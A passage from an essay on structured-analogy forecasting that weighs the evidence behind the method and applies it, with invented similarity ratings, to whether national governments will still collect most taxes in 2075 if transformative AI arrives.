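| Nikolopoulos and colleagues: five policy questions | Baseline | Errors 8.4% smaller | Errors 54.4% smaller |
| Litsiou and colleagues: one question about a mission | 22.6% correct | 27.3% correct | 57.1% correct |

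The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The first two percentages fit 12 correct answers from 53 students and 12 from 44. If those were the counts, the same number of students were right both times, and the percentage rose only because fewer students answered. The students had also seen the question before they tried analogies.

The large gains from discussion are also hard to interpret. Nikolopoulos and colleagues had only one discussion group, made up of five highly expert members. The groups in the space mission study had laptops and an internet connection, and their 57.1 per cent success rate is consistent with only four successes out of seven. However, *Forecasting the success of megaprojects with Judgmental methods* (Litsiou, 2021) reports the same ranking in a second experiment, about a large leisure development in a city centre. Groups came first, followed by Delphi (in which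 experts revise their forecasts after seeing anonymous feedback), structured analogies and unaided judgement.

Litsiou and colleagues also cite a review of ten comparisons from three studies, in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40 per cent. Green and Armstrong wrote that review themselves, so a large test by people with no stake in the method would be valuable. On present evidence, structured analogies probably help somewhat, but mostly when compared with unaided judgement, which is a low standard.

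### Who will collect taxes in 2075

Forecasters can try the procedure on a question about governance. If transformative AI arrives by 2045, will national governments still collect more than half of all tax in most G20 countries in 2075? Cities or regions, international bodies or private companies could collect it instead. Even this wording needs care, since Canada's provinces and towns already collect about as much tax as its federal government.

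A workable rule for finding cases is to look for times when new technology, new administrative methods or a powerful rival put pressure on whoever collected the most tax. The table lists eight such cases, with invented similarity ratings. Rater A thinks the most important similarity is a change in how people produce wealth, while Rater B thinks it is the presence of a rival able to take over tax collection.

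| Case | Main collector before | Did it remain so? | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1300 | The Church, through tithes | No, the crown overtook it | 2 | 6 |
| Siena, 1557 | The commune | No, a duke took the city | 1 | 5 |
| Bengal, 1765 | The local Mughal ruler | No, the East India Company took over | 2 | 9 |
| Britain, 1780–1850 | The national government | Yes | 8 | 2 |
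| Japan, 1868–1873 | Regional lords | No, a national land tax replaced theirs | 3 | 6 |
| United States, 1900–1945 | Local governments | No, the federal government overtook them | 5 | 4 |
| European integration since 1957 | National governments | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Spread of the internet, 1995–2020 | National governments | Yes | 7 | 3 |

The tithes in the first row nominally took a tenth of farm produce every year, far more than Edward I's occasional taxes. The last row includes a failed forecast by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, who predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997) that computer networks would put much of people's wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors. Taxes still take about a third of national income in rich countries.

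The main collector kept its position in three of the eight cases, or 38 per cent. The probability that national governments keep theirs is $18/31 \approx 58$ per cent with Rater A's weights and $8/38 \approx 21$ per cent with Rater B's. If the administrator used only the closest case, Rater A would predict that national governments remain in charge, as in Britain, and Rater B would predict that companies take over, as in Bengal.

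The two raters agree about every historical fact in the table but disagree about what causes a tax collector to lose its position. The procedure has no step for settling this, but it does make the disagreement visible. Without the procedure, one writer would mention Britain, another would mention Bengal, and each would think the other had chosen a poor comparison.

Eight cases are also too few. Even if they were independent and equally relevant, three out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent interval. They aren't independent, though. Japan's reformers studied European governments, and the last two rows cover many of the same countries in the same years. If $n$ cases all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

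$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight cases are worth about two and a half.

The second step is hard to follow without bias for famous events, because anyone who can name Siena as a case knows how it ended. Researchers could divide the work. One person would write the rule for including cases, another would find every case that fits it, and a third would rate similarity from descriptions with the names and endings removed, as in the space mission study. This would probably also turn up many more cases in which nothing happened, such as a tax office that survived. People rarely remember such cases, so the list above is full of upheavals.

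Hadshar's argument about cooperation would still apply to a better list, because every tax collector on it would have needed clerks, soldiers or willing taxpayers.

### From months to generations

Green and Armstrong asked experts to choose among possible decisions, which is much easier than imagining the possibilities. Someone forecasting English taxation in 1300 might have listed the king, the Church and the great lords, but not a parliament elected by all adults that taxed wages before workers received them. The list of outcomes for the 2075 tax question could have a similar gap. The procedure gives no probability to an outcome that nobody lists or that appears in none of the past cases.

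In the same study, experts with direct experience of the closest analogy got the best results. Nobody has direct experience of a change that took three centuries. Some people have experience of faster changes, such as officials who worked in Soviet finance ministries in 1991, and they might be worth asking. But they would know how a state loses its revenue in a crisis and would not know how an authority declines slowly while everyone still pays it.

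*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that covered periods of up to 25 years. Specialists had done better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which states' borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where expertise didn't help. The question of who collects taxes is probably more like the borders question, since both depend on whether a state keeps its authority. So some forecasts 25 years ahead are useful, but success on one slow-moving subject may not carry over to another.

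Slow feedback makes it hard to improve predictions. Researchers need about 90 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a method that is right 46 per cent of the time and one that is right 32 per cent of the time. Pay disputes could supply that many in a few years. Questions about government after transformative AI take decades to resolve, and asking 90 of them at once wouldn't help much, because the answers would all depend on the same technology and the same few powerful countries.

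Forecasters could get earlier feedback by asking what each rater's view of the cases implies for the near future. If Rater A is right, national tax offices will probably cope with AI by adapting their methods, as they did with the internet. If Rater B is right, outside suppliers will probably start to take over decisions as well as paperwork. Forecasters might therefore ask whether, by 2032, any G20 country will let a private company's system issue final tax assessments without an official's approval, or whether any national government will lose access to its own tax records in a dispute with a supplier. The answers would give some reason to trust one rater's sense of similarity more than the other's, though a rater who is right about 2032 could still be wrong about 2075.
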